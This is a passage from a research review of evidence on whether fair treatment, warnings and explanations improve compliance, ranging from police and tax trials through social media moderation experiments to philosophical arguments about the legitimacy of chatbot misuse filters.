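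Trained officers gave people more chance to speak, showed them more respect and were less often rude. They also made over 60% fewer arrests. Over the nine-month trial, their streets averaged 26.1 recorded crimes, compared with 30.6 on the other streets, although the two groups had started level. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14%.

The fall in crime fits Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment leads people to see the police as legitimate and therefore to obey the law. But residents of the streets with trained officers did not rate the police as any more legitimate, or even as fairer overall, though they were less likely than others to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Tyler's account of how fairness works. They note that untrained officers still did roughly half of the policing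 on many of these streets, which may have diluted the effect on residents' opinions. The trial could also have missed a very small change.

The crime figures are also open to some doubt. Police write the incident reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may write fewer reports. Residents' calls to the police did not fall significantly. But recorded crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests, so differences in arrests probably do not explain the whole drop.

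Training seems to change how officers behave. In a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025) found improvements on every measure of procedural justice. The effect on the public's view of police legitimacy is less clear. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a systematic review of earlier police programmes, reports positive average effects on every outcome, including compliance and satisfaction, but the effect on legitimacy was the only one that was not statistically significant.

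### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

The criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020) argue in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that nobody has shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people who say the police treat them fairly also say they obey the law. Something else could explain both answers. For example, a woman who grew up trusting the police may remember a traffic stop as fair and also drive within the speed limit, whatever the officer said to her. Surveys that Tyler and Meares later ran with Facebook and Twitter users have the same weakness.

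Nagin and Telep say their objection would hold even if researchers ran more experiments. They think people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and historical influences, so one pleasant conversation is unlikely to change those views much. They especially doubt that courtesy would prevent robbery or assault, since almost everyone already agrees that the law is right to forbid those. By their argument, courtesy could have more effect on obedience to rules that people do not already accept as moral, and many chatbot rules, such as limits on security research, are of that kind. A new company also has less history to shape users' views, so each encounter could matter more.

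Tyler replied to an earlier version of this critique that experiments in other settings provided strong enough evidence for police reform to go ahead. The disagreement is partly about how much proof a reform needs. If courteous policing costs little and people deserve it anyway, weak evidence that it increases compliance may be enough. Nagin and Telep agree that fair treatment is worth having for its own sake, but want policymakers to be told plainly how uncertain its effect on crime is. David Thacher argues in *The limits of procedural justice* that even a tactic that makes people comply needs moral scrutiny, since courtesy can also help an authority enforce unfair rules.

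In the thesis *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, Krisztián Pósch tried to answer the objection with better methods. Pósch reanalysed the Scottish data, ran several new experiments and concluded that police encounters do affect legitimacy by changing how fairly treated people feel. Pósch used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. Researchers can randomly choose which drivers get a leaflet, but not which drivers feel fairly treated, so they generally have to assume that nothing else, such as a driver's upbringing, shapes both that feeling and the driver's view of the police.

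Many newer studies use vignettes, which are short invented stories or videos of police encounters. Random assignment makes vignette experiments better than surveys for judging causes. But a story about a rude officer may also lead readers to assume that the stop was illegal, and they may rate the police lower for that reason instead. Nivette, Nägel and Stan (2024), in *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice*, reviewed 20 vignette studies to see how well they dealt with problems of this kind. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2026) treats the same difficulty as a reason for caution about causal claims. What people say about a stranger's encounter may also differ from what they do after an officer stops them.

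*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports an experiment in which about 500 participants judged a police department that had punished someone. Fair procedures raised the department's average legitimacy rating from 3.57 to 4.29. The rating was 3.36 when participants morally agreed with the punished act and 4.50 when they disagreed, so their moral view of the act mattered more than the procedure. The hobbyist sees nothing wrong with testing her own router, so a considerate message would probably only soften her view of a company that suspended her for it.

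### What happens when people receive a warning

The policing trials changed how officers spoke to people, but they did not test specific warnings. The best-known programmes that warn named people use focused deterrence. In Boston in the mid-1990s, police, prosecutors and community workers called gang members to meetings and told them that a shooting by any member would bring a crackdown on the whole gang, for anything from drug dealing to old warrants. They also offered help finding work and getting treatment. Anthony Braga and colleagues found that the city's youth homicides fell by 63% after the programme began.

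In *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (2018), Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan combined 24 evaluations of these programmes and found a moderate average reduction in crime (*d* of about 0.38). None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Cities also tend to start these programmes when violence is unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

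Even if the whole effect is real, it does not show what a warning achieves alone. The gang members also received offers of help, heard from people in their own community and sometimes saw the police carry out the threat against another gang. In *Attention Felons* (2007), Andrew Papachristos, Tracey Meares and Jeffrey Fagan tried to separate the effects of the parts of a Chicago programme for people with records of gun violence. Meetings with these people were more strongly associated with falling homicide than gun seizures or federal prosecutions were. But the meetings combined a warning, respectful treatment and an offer of help, and the researchers could not assign districts at random.

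Court notices provide a cleaner test of whether warnings make people obey. New York City police hand out summonses for minor offences such as drinking in public, and anyone who misses the court date faces an arrest warrant. The old form made the date easy to overlook. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah, examines a new form that put the time and place at the top and clearly stated the consequences of not appearing. Missed appearances fell by 13%, from about 47% to 41%. In a separate randomised experiment, text messages before the date reduced them by 21%, from about 38% to 30%.

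The city did not add patrols or offer people help in return for coming to court, so clearer and better-timed information probably produced most of the change. This is strong evidence that notice can change behavior, but many of the people who missed court had presumably forgotten the date or lost the form. A reminder let them do what they already meant to do, and it would have less effect on someone who had decided not to go. The finding applies best to users who break a chatbot's rules because they never understood them.

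Fishbane and colleagues also found that members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think that defendants missed court on purpose, and that this belief made them less supportive of reminders and more supportive of punishment. The people who design a company's penalties could easily make the same mistake about its users.

An Austrian experiment on television licence fees gives deterrence theory more support. In *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2013), Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler randomly varied letters to more than 50,000 people suspected of not paying. Receiving any letter made people much more likely to register. Stressing the high risk of detection and the legal consequences increased registrations further, while appealing to fairness towards those who paid made no clear difference. Because the letters were otherwise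 similar, the further increase can be attributed to the threat rather than to being contacted.

Threats can also backfire with people who know how to respond to them. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), by Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian, describes an experiment in which Minnesota's tax authority sent letters to a random group of taxpayers, saying it would closely examine their next returns. Low and middle earners reported more than similar people who received no letter, but high earners reported less. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers, who often have professional advisers, may treat a return as the opening offer in a negotiation.

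In *A Letter from the Tax Office* (2006), Michael Wenzel tested whether courtesy and explanation improve compliance. He worked with the Australian tax authority on reminders to people who had missed a filing deadline. Some received the usual letter, some a letter that explained the authority's position more fully, and some a more considerately worded one. Both new versions brought better compliance than the usual letter. Everyone received a reminder, so notice alone cannot explain the difference. The study also measured what people did, which makes it more persuasive than a survey about how they felt.

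Speed cameras are the closest parallel to enforcement by software, since they catch drivers without any conversation. In 2017, police in Queensland added a letter to about half of some 16,000 speeding fines, chosen at random. The letter explained how the state sets speed limits, how many people die in crashes caused by speeding and how the money from fines pays for safer roads. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who received the letter committed 11% fewer speeding offences than those who received only the fine. The letter had no detectable effect on younger drivers or on other traffic offences.

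The effect is less convincing because it appeared in only one age group, and facts about road deaths might explain part of it, as in the breath-test trial. But every driver faced the same penalty, so the threat of a fine does not explain the difference. The letter came too late to warn drivers about that offence. It was closer to a statement of reasons, and it seems to have influenced what some drivers did next.

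## Do warnings and explanations change what users of online platforms do?

Online platforms send users messages before they break a rule, as New York's court reminders did, and after, as the letter to drivers in the Queensland speeding trial did. Sometimes a message reaches a user who has broken a rule but could still lose their account. Platforms also record what users do next, so researchers can often measure behaviour instead of asking people about it.

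Most of the main experiments ran on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook between 2016 and 2022, and they concern posts that other people can read, not private requests to a chatbot. Violations usually count only if a moderator or filter detects them, so a user who learns to disguise insults looks the same in the data as one who stops insulting people.

### Before the user posts

In 2016 the researcher J. Nathan Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit discussion group with about 13 million subscribers. For a month, they randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would show a short message at the top. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that the group had 1,200 moderators.

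The message raised the chance that a newcomer's first comment complied with the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5% to roughly 61%. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average. Grüning, Kamin and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, suggest that people join in more readily when they know what the group accepts and expect less abuse. Vague rules can instead have a chilling effect on participation.

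However, violations can increase even when the compliance rate rises. If 100 newcomers would have commented once each without the message and 170 did with it, rule-breaking comments would have risen from about 48 to about 66. The message may also have attracted people who were already more careful, in addition to making the same people more careful. And because it combined the rules with a threat of removal and a reminder that many moderators were watching, we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

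General appeals to behave well seem to have less effect. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed. On entry, some saw one of seven messages appealing to such things as social norms, empathy or the reader's reputation. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Participants reacted to other people's posts on an artificial site, so the result is not directly comparable with Matias's.

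Twitter, now X, tested a prompt that appeared just before a user sent a reply that a classifier had judged offensive. The user saw the text again, was asked whether they wanted to review it, and could send, edit or delete it. In a six-week experiment described in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, randomly assigned 219,052 users either to see these prompts or never to see them.

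Users who could receive prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who could not, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20, though they sent about as many replies in total. When prompted, people sent 69% of the replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers read 100 of the revised replies and found that only 37 were milder than the original. In many of the others, the user had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word, and three were worse. About 17 of every 100 prompts led someone to soften or drop a reply.

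The prompts also had some effect on what people wrote later. About 13% fewer users in the prompted group went on to write at least five offensive replies. But with each new prompt, people became more likely to send the reply unchanged. The experiment was too short to show whether the overall benefit would have lasted.

The prompt was more specific than Matias's message because it showed users their own words, but it threatened no penalty. Some users may have guessed that Twitter was watching them, and others probably just needed a moment to calm down. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier on about 95% of the replies they checked, and mistaken prompts did little harm because users could still click "Tweet". A hobbyist who received a similar prompt about her router could confirm her request and carry on, which she can't do when a filter blocks it.

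### Before a penalty

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, came closer to testing a specific warning. They wanted to warn people who had reason to believe Twitter might suspend them. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 tweets containing hateful terms, identified recently created accounts among the senders and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. From the followers of 27 suspended accounts, they then selected 4,327 who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets over the previous month.

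The researchers randomly divided these followers into seven groups. Six groups each received a different warning, and the seventh received nothing. Every warning named an account the person followed, said that it had been suspended and added that the sender suspected hateful language was the reason. The rest of the message varied in one of three ways:

- **Cost.** One version said that the person might be suspended temporarily. The harsher one, which NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* reproduces, said that they might lose their posts, friends and followers and never get the account back.
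- **Legitimacy.** A polite version acknowledged that "you have every right to express yourself". In its counterpart, the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter.
- **Credibility.** This pair varied how likely the threat of suspension was to seem real.

In the week after receiving a warning of any kind, people reduced the hateful share of their tweets by 0.7 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the earlier average of about 7%. A month after the warning, the effect was gone.

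Before the experiment, Yildirim and colleagues publicly registered their prediction that the stronger version of each message would work better than the weaker one. None of the three comparisons found a significant difference. The polite warning produced the largest fall, of 15% to 20%. This is at most a hint that courtesy helps, because only about 620 people received each message, and one of the six messages would come out on top even if all were equally good.

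The messages about what users stood to lose had the smallest effect, which fits poorly with deterrence theory. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. The comparison group received no message, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of having a stranger address you in public. A seventh message that mentioned neither hate speech nor suspension would have helped to separate the two.

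The warnings also came from accounts the researchers had created, each with around 100 followers, rather than from Twitter. Recipients heard about a penalty from someone who could not impose it, so an official warning might have had a larger effect. It might also have provoked people who resented the company, and Yildirim and colleagues urged Twitter to test for such a backlash before adopting the idea.

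### Was the threat believable?

A warning is also less convincing if people can see others breaking the same rule without consequences. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured how often Twitter acted on hate speech shortly before it changed owners in late 2022. They sampled 540,000 tweets posted on one day that September and had native speakers label them. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Only 8.4% of the users who had posted hate speech had lost their accounts.

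Even 8.4% overstates the threat. Twitter suspends people for many reasons, and Tonneau and colleagues found no detectable difference in suspensions between users who posted hateful tweets and otherwise similar users who did not. What should matter to someone deciding whether to heed a warning is the extra risk from carrying on. In the simple deterrence model, the threat of a penalty stops that person when

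*g* < (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*c*,

where *g* and *c* are again the gain from breaking the rule and the cost of the penalty, *p*₁ is the chance of a penalty for someone who continues and *p*₀ the chance for someone who stops. Say that a user values her account at $100. If *p*₁ is 8.4% and *p*₀ is zero, stopping saves her an expected $8.40. If *p*₀ is 8%, it saves her 40 cents.

Users don't know these figures, so a warning can make the risk seem larger than it is, at least for a while. That would fit the suspension-warning experiment, in which people changed their language for a week and then returned to their old habits. But Yildirim and colleagues did not ask recipients how likely they thought a suspension was, and Twitter's enforcement may have changed between 2020 and 2022.

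The same warning would have been more believable about other offences such as scams, since tweets containing scams were about 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets. Chatbot companies can give even more believable warnings, because a classifier that checks every request can catch a repeat offence within seconds. They are more likely to have trouble with people like the hobbyist, who will see a threat carried out but not understand what she did to deserve it.

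### After a removal

When a platform removes a post, it is too late to prevent the violation, but the platform can still explain its decision, and many users seem to need an explanation. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*).

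*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Moderators explained some removals and not others, and users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. The researchers estimated that explaining every removal could reduce the chance of another removal by 20%. Explanations in written comments were associated with better results than short tags attached to the post. The Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School summarises these results in a guide for companies, *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*.

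These explanations were not assigned at random. Moderators who explain may run friendlier groups, or may save their explanations for people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Either would make explanations look more effective than they are. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit, also casts doubt on the advantage of longer messages. It found that longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, particularly when the offence was serious. Perhaps long messages annoy people, but moderators may also write more to users who are already causing trouble.

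A randomised trial that Tom Tyler and several colleagues ran with Facebook avoids this problem. In the week after their posts were removed, some users received a message about the rules and the fairness of the company's procedures. SMGI reports a small but statistically significant improvement in how well they followed the rules, compared with users who received no such message. This is the most direct evidence that telling people more after a removal can change what they do. Since the message covered both the rules and the procedures, it is less clear whether it worked by teaching users about the rules or by improving their opinion of Facebook.

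The message also led to fewer appeals. SMGI presents this as a success, and it is one if users understood that the decision was correct. But a persuasive message could discourage appeals from people whom the company had wrongly penalised. To tell these apart, a company would need to check whether the missing appeals would have succeeded.

### What happens when software enforces the rules

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied a Facebook system that acted without waiting for a human. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the system hid the comment from most readers without telling its author. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

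The researchers could not randomly decide whom Facebook moderated, but the thresholds gave them something close to an experiment. A comment that scores just above a threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it, so their authors should be similar too. The match between score and treatment was imperfect, since users could report low-scoring comments and other systems could exempt high-scoring ones. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of deletion as

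(change in later violations at the threshold) / (change in the chance of deletion at the threshold).

For example, if authors just above the threshold had 0.06 fewer later violations on average than those just below it, and their comments were 50 percentage points more likely to be deleted, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations. This method is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

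The data covered 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. Among people with no recent violations, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion with a warning reduced that number by about 0.12, or roughly half. The reduction lasted at least 28 days, the longest period the researchers examined. Users who received the warning also posted less at first, but after three weeks the difference was no longer detectable. They seem to have gone back to posting as usual, with fewer violations.

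Hiding a comment without telling its author had no detectable effect on what that person did next, which is unsurprising because people can't learn from a restriction they don't know about. But comparing hiding with deletion doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. People whose comments were deleted both lost the comment and received a message, and either could have changed their behaviour. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people, who received no warning, probably because they no longer had a provocative comment to answer.

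When repeat offenders broke the rules, Facebook deleted the comment and also barred them from posting for 24 hours. Their later violations fell by about as much as those of first offenders who received only a warning. The suspension may still have helped, because people who have already broken a rule may be harder to influence, and a warning alone might have done less for them. The study compared each group with similar people just below the threshold, so it did not directly test suspensions against warnings.

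*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments on silent filtering at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, each with 100,000 users. The first filter, in 2022, reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because it acted only after someone reported them. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter reduced the amount of offensive content users posted, or changed how often they visited or how much they wrote.

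Grüning and Katsaros suggest that a likely reason is that the platform didn't tell people their posts were being filtered, and they expect filtering would work better if it did. Their experiments are weak evidence for that. Nextdoor randomly chose which users would have offensive content filtered out of what they read, so an offensive writer's posts were hidden from some neighbours whichever group the writer was in. The results show that people who see less offensive content don't start to write more politely. The Facebook study gives better evidence about undisclosed restrictions, because it followed the people whose comments the system had hidden.

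### Does feeling fairly treated prevent the next violation?

Tyler's theory predicts that users who think a platform treated them fairly will be more willing to follow its rules. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (2022), which studied people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hate, abuse or self-harm. Twitter invited 186,405 of them to take a survey, and 10,487 started it. The researchers then checked who broke a rule again over the next 90 days.

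Many respondents seemed not to have understood the rules. A quarter said that Twitter had no rules about appropriate behaviour or that they weren't sure whether it did, although the company had notified all of them of a violation within the past month. A third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate, while 1.6% admitted wanting to harm someone. People may understate their own malice, but if even half of these answers are honest, a clear explanation could help many users.

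People who felt more fairly treated were less likely to break a rule again (standardised beta = −0.05). Since 22% of respondents reoffended, the predicted difference in reoffending is about 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of felt fairness (0.05 × √(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ 0.02). The whole model, which also included people's past violations, explained 3% of the variation in reoffending.

This small association does not show that a fairer message would reduce reoffending, because Nagin and Telep's objection to surveys about the police applies here too. Everyone surveyed had been through much the same procedure, in which Twitter made them acknowledge the violation and delete the tweet before they could use their account again. Differences in how fair it felt must therefore have come largely from the users and their cases. For example, people who valued free speech more were somewhat more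 likely to reoffend, and they may also resent any removal. A more considerate notice might improve their opinion of the process without changing what they post.

Low participation adds to the uncertainty, because the 5.6% of invited users who started the survey may differ from those who ignored it. Katsaros and colleagues accept that their study can't establish cause and effect, and they call for experiments that vary the procedure itself. The SMGI guide, which Katsaros co-wrote, is less careful and presents the same study to companies as showing how transparency, voice and respect can lead to fewer violations.

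Even if the whole association between felt fairness and reoffending were causal, a message would reduce reoffending only as far as it changed how people felt. If it raised felt fairness by half a standard deviation, far more than the Queensland breath-test script raised drivers' satisfaction, reoffending would fall by about 1 percentage point, from 22% to 21%. A trial would need around 27,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Large platforms could easily run one, but a small company that tried a politer notice on a few hundred users would learn almost nothing about reoffending.

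### Would a warning work as well as a suspension?

The messages that changed behaviour were all specific. They listed what moderators would remove, showed users the reply in question or came with the deletion of a particular comment. This suggests that specific messages work better than vague ones, but none of these experiments compared a specific and a vague version of the same message. A company could test whether naming the rule matters by sending half of its users a notice that names it and the other half a notice that says only that they broke the rules.

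The evidence for any particular tone is weaker. The advantage of the polite warning on Twitter could have been due to chance. In the Reddit data, Zhou and colleagues found that warm, positive messages were associated with fewer repeat violations, but moderators may be warmer towards people who have done little wrong. As with courteous policing, weak evidence may be enough to justify a polite notice, but not to predict that politeness will reduce violations.

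How long a warning's effect lasts may depend on whether the platform also takes action. One tweet from a stranger changed people's language for a week, while an official warning that arrived with a deletion was associated with better behaviour for at least four weeks. The two studies differed in many other ways, including the offence and the measure of success. The newer Nextdoor experiments and 2026 Reddit study do not settle the question, because neither repeats the suspension-warning test, which is more than six years old.

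None of these studies randomly assigned users facing suspension to either a real warning with a chance to change or immediate suspension, which is the comparison a company needs when deciding whether to warn first. The existing experiments mostly compare a message with no message, so they can show that a warning is better than doing nothing, but not that it prevents as many violations as a suspension would. A trial comparing warnings with suspensions would also have to count the harm that warned users did before they stopped, and the number of people in each group who turned out to have broken no rule.

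Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that platforms hesitate to randomise enforcement because leaving some rule-breakers alone exposes other people to harm, and because abusers could exploit the experiment if they found out about it. These objections are strongest for threats of violence and much weaker for spam or a borderline request to a chatbot. A company could exclude the dangerous cases and run the trial on the rest. If it preferred not to randomise at all, it could use its own thresholds, as Facebook's researchers did, and compare users who just met the threshold for suspension with those who fell just short and received a warning.

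## Can a machine be a legitimate enforcer, and do people accept it as one?

Normative legitimacy (having the right to enforce a rule) and perceived legitimacy (being accepted as the enforcer) need separate answers. A company's warnings could reduce violations even if it has no right to enforce the rule. Even if it has that right, users could still refuse to accept software as the enforcer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) warns that the public could reject the power of even a perfectly benevolent AI system.

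### Whose authority is it?

A misuse filter has no authority of its own. If it suspends the hobbyist, it acts for the company, much as a speed camera acts for the police. It can also exceed the company's authority. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives the example of online copyright. Platforms usually escape liability for pirated material if they block it promptly, so they have more to lose by leaving up a pirated video than by removing a lawful one. They predictably remove too much, and Lazar argues that they are rewriting copyright law without any authority to do so. A hacking filter that blocks work the published policy allows oversteps in a similar way, although a chatbot company can change its own policy, while platforms can't change copyright law.

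*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* is more lenient about rule by algorithm, arguing that secrecy makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. That may be true of the software alone, but people decide what a filter looks for and what happens to those it flags. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees with Lazar that such design choices are a form of governing and need to meet the same standards. If so, the company owes the hobbyist whatever it would owe her if an employee had read her message.

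### Consent and the freedom to leave

The company's most obvious claim is that she agreed to its terms, but a click is weak evidence that someone has accepted an authority, even if it is often enough to make a contract. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Nearly all agreed to its terms, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

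Lazar compares authorising secret power to consenting to something without knowing what it is. Notice would make a user's agreement better informed, for example through a short summary at sign-up and a message whenever a rule changes. But she hasn't agreed to the enforced rule if it differs from the one she read. Her agreement also doesn't bind anyone else, such as a person who never opened an account but is reported by a chatbot.

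A company might reply that anyone who dislikes its rules can leave. The philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor man who stays in his country to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. A chatbot user is much better off than Hume's passenger, as long as another service can do the same work and she can take her files with her.

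She also has to know that she has a reason to leave, and she may not if the restriction is hidden. A specific warning gives her time to move her work before she loses access.

Even when users can leave easily, their leaving may not do much to correct a bad rule. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the firm loses its best critics. If security researchers abandon a chatbot because of its hacking filter, the remaining users will complain less, and the company may conclude that the filter is working well.

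### Does following the rule help the user?

Joseph Raz's theory of authority doesn't depend on consent. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority must be useful to the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions:

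- People must be more likely to do what they already have reason to do if they follow the authority than if they work it out for themselves.
- The matter must be one in which acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.

The hobbyist already has good reason not to help anyone break into other people's systems. If she were unsure whether her test might affect a neighbour's network, following the filter could help her act on that reason. To apply Raz's first condition roughly, let *q* be the chance that the filter is right about a request like hers, *H* the harm if she carries on when it is right, and *L* her loss if she stops when it is wrong. She does better by stopping if

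*qH* > (1 − *q*)*L*.

In the earlier illustration, about 9% of the people a filter flagged had broken the rule. With *q* at 9%, stopping makes sense only if *H* is at least about ten times *L*. An attack on a hospital could easily meet that condition, so it might be right to obey even an inaccurate filter on very dangerous subjects. A test of her own router probably would not meet it, especially as she knows who owns the router, which is information the filter lacks.

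This fits Raz's view that an authority can bind some people and not others. He suggested in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Similarly, the hobbyist could owe the company obedience on subjects she knows little about, but not on the security of her own equipment.

The company could still argue for one rule for everybody, since it can't tell the hobbyist from a burglar. Placani imagines a yacht club that bans inflatable toys from its marina. A member who has no view about toys may still have reason to obey, because she wants the club to run well. The hobbyist may likewise want a chatbot that burglars can't use. That argument works only if the company bases its rule mainly on reasons its users share, not just on its wish to avoid bad publicity.

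Raz's conditions concern a duty to obey. A company can refuse a request even if the person asking has no duty to obey the company, just as a locksmith can decline a job without having any authority over the customer. The company needs a stronger justification to punish a customer for an alleged breach or accuse her to someone else.

Raz adds that nobody can be an authority unless the people subject to it can know that it meets the conditions. A specific warning identifies the rule and the alleged breach, but the hobbyist also needs error rates for her subject to know how often the filter is right. Placani objects that even good evidence of this kind would show only that it makes sense to act as if the authority were legitimate. This distinction matters more to a company that claims a right to punish than to a user deciding whether to stop, because people often go along with a rule for convenience.

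Raz's test also leaves out who chose the authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's first condition fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A company could give excellent directions to people who had no say in whether it should direct them.

### Does the company have to explain itself to the public?

Lazar thinks anyone who governs others must use power for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. In his view, good results can't make up for lacking that right, so people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

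Using power properly includes applying clear rules that people know in advance and treating like cases alike. Someone facing an adverse decision should also be able to see the evidence and defend herself. A published rule, a specific warning and a statement of reasons would each meet part of these requirements. Lazar complained that an earlier OpenAI model refused prompts for opaque reasons that were hard to connect to the company's vague terms of service.

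He also argues that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are using their power properly. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, she can't check that the order is genuine, so it gives her no reason to obey. Likewise, an AI agent's order to stop testing her router would give the hobbyist no reason to obey if she couldn't find out who had authorised the agent.

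Lazar thinks the company owes explanations mainly to the political community, so it need not explain every decision to every user, and an account of the whole system may be enough. A company could therefore meet this duty by publishing a thorough report on its filters, without telling the hobbyist anything about her case. Her claim to notice rests instead on the right to see the evidence and answer it.

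One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can show whether a drug works, that patients have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors want their patients to recover. A company can test a filter's accuracy, though less easily than a drug's. But the company's interests differ from the user's, because misuse could cause a scandal, while a wrongful block does the company very little harm.

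Lazar thinks governing requires democratic authorisation, which no chatbot company has. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argued that even if companies adopt fair procedures, their authority still does not come from the consent of the governed. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can make moderation less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. If this is right, better notice will never give a company full authority, and only public law could supply what is missing. However, Lazar accepts looser standards when little is at stake, such as when a chatbot declines to write one program.

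### Do people comply more when a bot enforces the rule?

Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit users complied more, and withdrew less, after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a moderation team's shared account. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after a team's, and 0.045 higher than after an individual moderator's. The study covered 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025, and 967 bot accounts sent 86% of them. The researchers counted an account as a bot if its name contained "bot" or "auto".

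The researchers calculated each user's compliance as

(1 − *W*)(1 − *R*),

where *W* is the estimated probability that the user withdrew and *R* the probability that the user resisted. *W* rises as someone posts less than before, and reaches one half when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. *R* depends on how often moderators act against the user again, relative to how much the user posts. It stays near zero until that rate approaches one half.

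By these formulas, someone who posts as much as before but has a repeat-moderation rate of 0.3 scores about 0.92, while someone who posts half as much and never breaks a rule again scores only 0.84. The score depends mostly on how active people stay, so the bots' lead is better evidence that fewer users withdrew than that more of them followed the rules.

Bots also deal with milder cases. The table shows the share of each type of moderator's messages that concerned each kind of problem, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' counts. It omits uncategorized messages and a small group based on members' reports.

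| Reason for the message | Bots | Team accounts | Individual moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or with too few votes from other users | 62% | 19% | 17% |
| Wrong format | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Low-quality or unsourced post | 6% | 17% | 17% |
| Off-topic or against a group's rules | 9% | 30% | 28% |
| Spam or scam | 3% | 8% | 19% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.6% | 7% | 4% |

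The most common kind of bot message has little to do with misconduct. For example, a user whose account is too new can often solve the problem by waiting.

At most, the mix of cases could explain about two-thirds of the bots' lead over teams in compliance scores and all of their lead over individual moderators. Average scores ranged from 0.765 for harmful or illegal content to 0.878 for formatting problems. If every message about accounts or formatting scored the highest average and every other message the lowest, the mix alone would put bots about 0.05 ahead of teams and 0.06 ahead of individuals.

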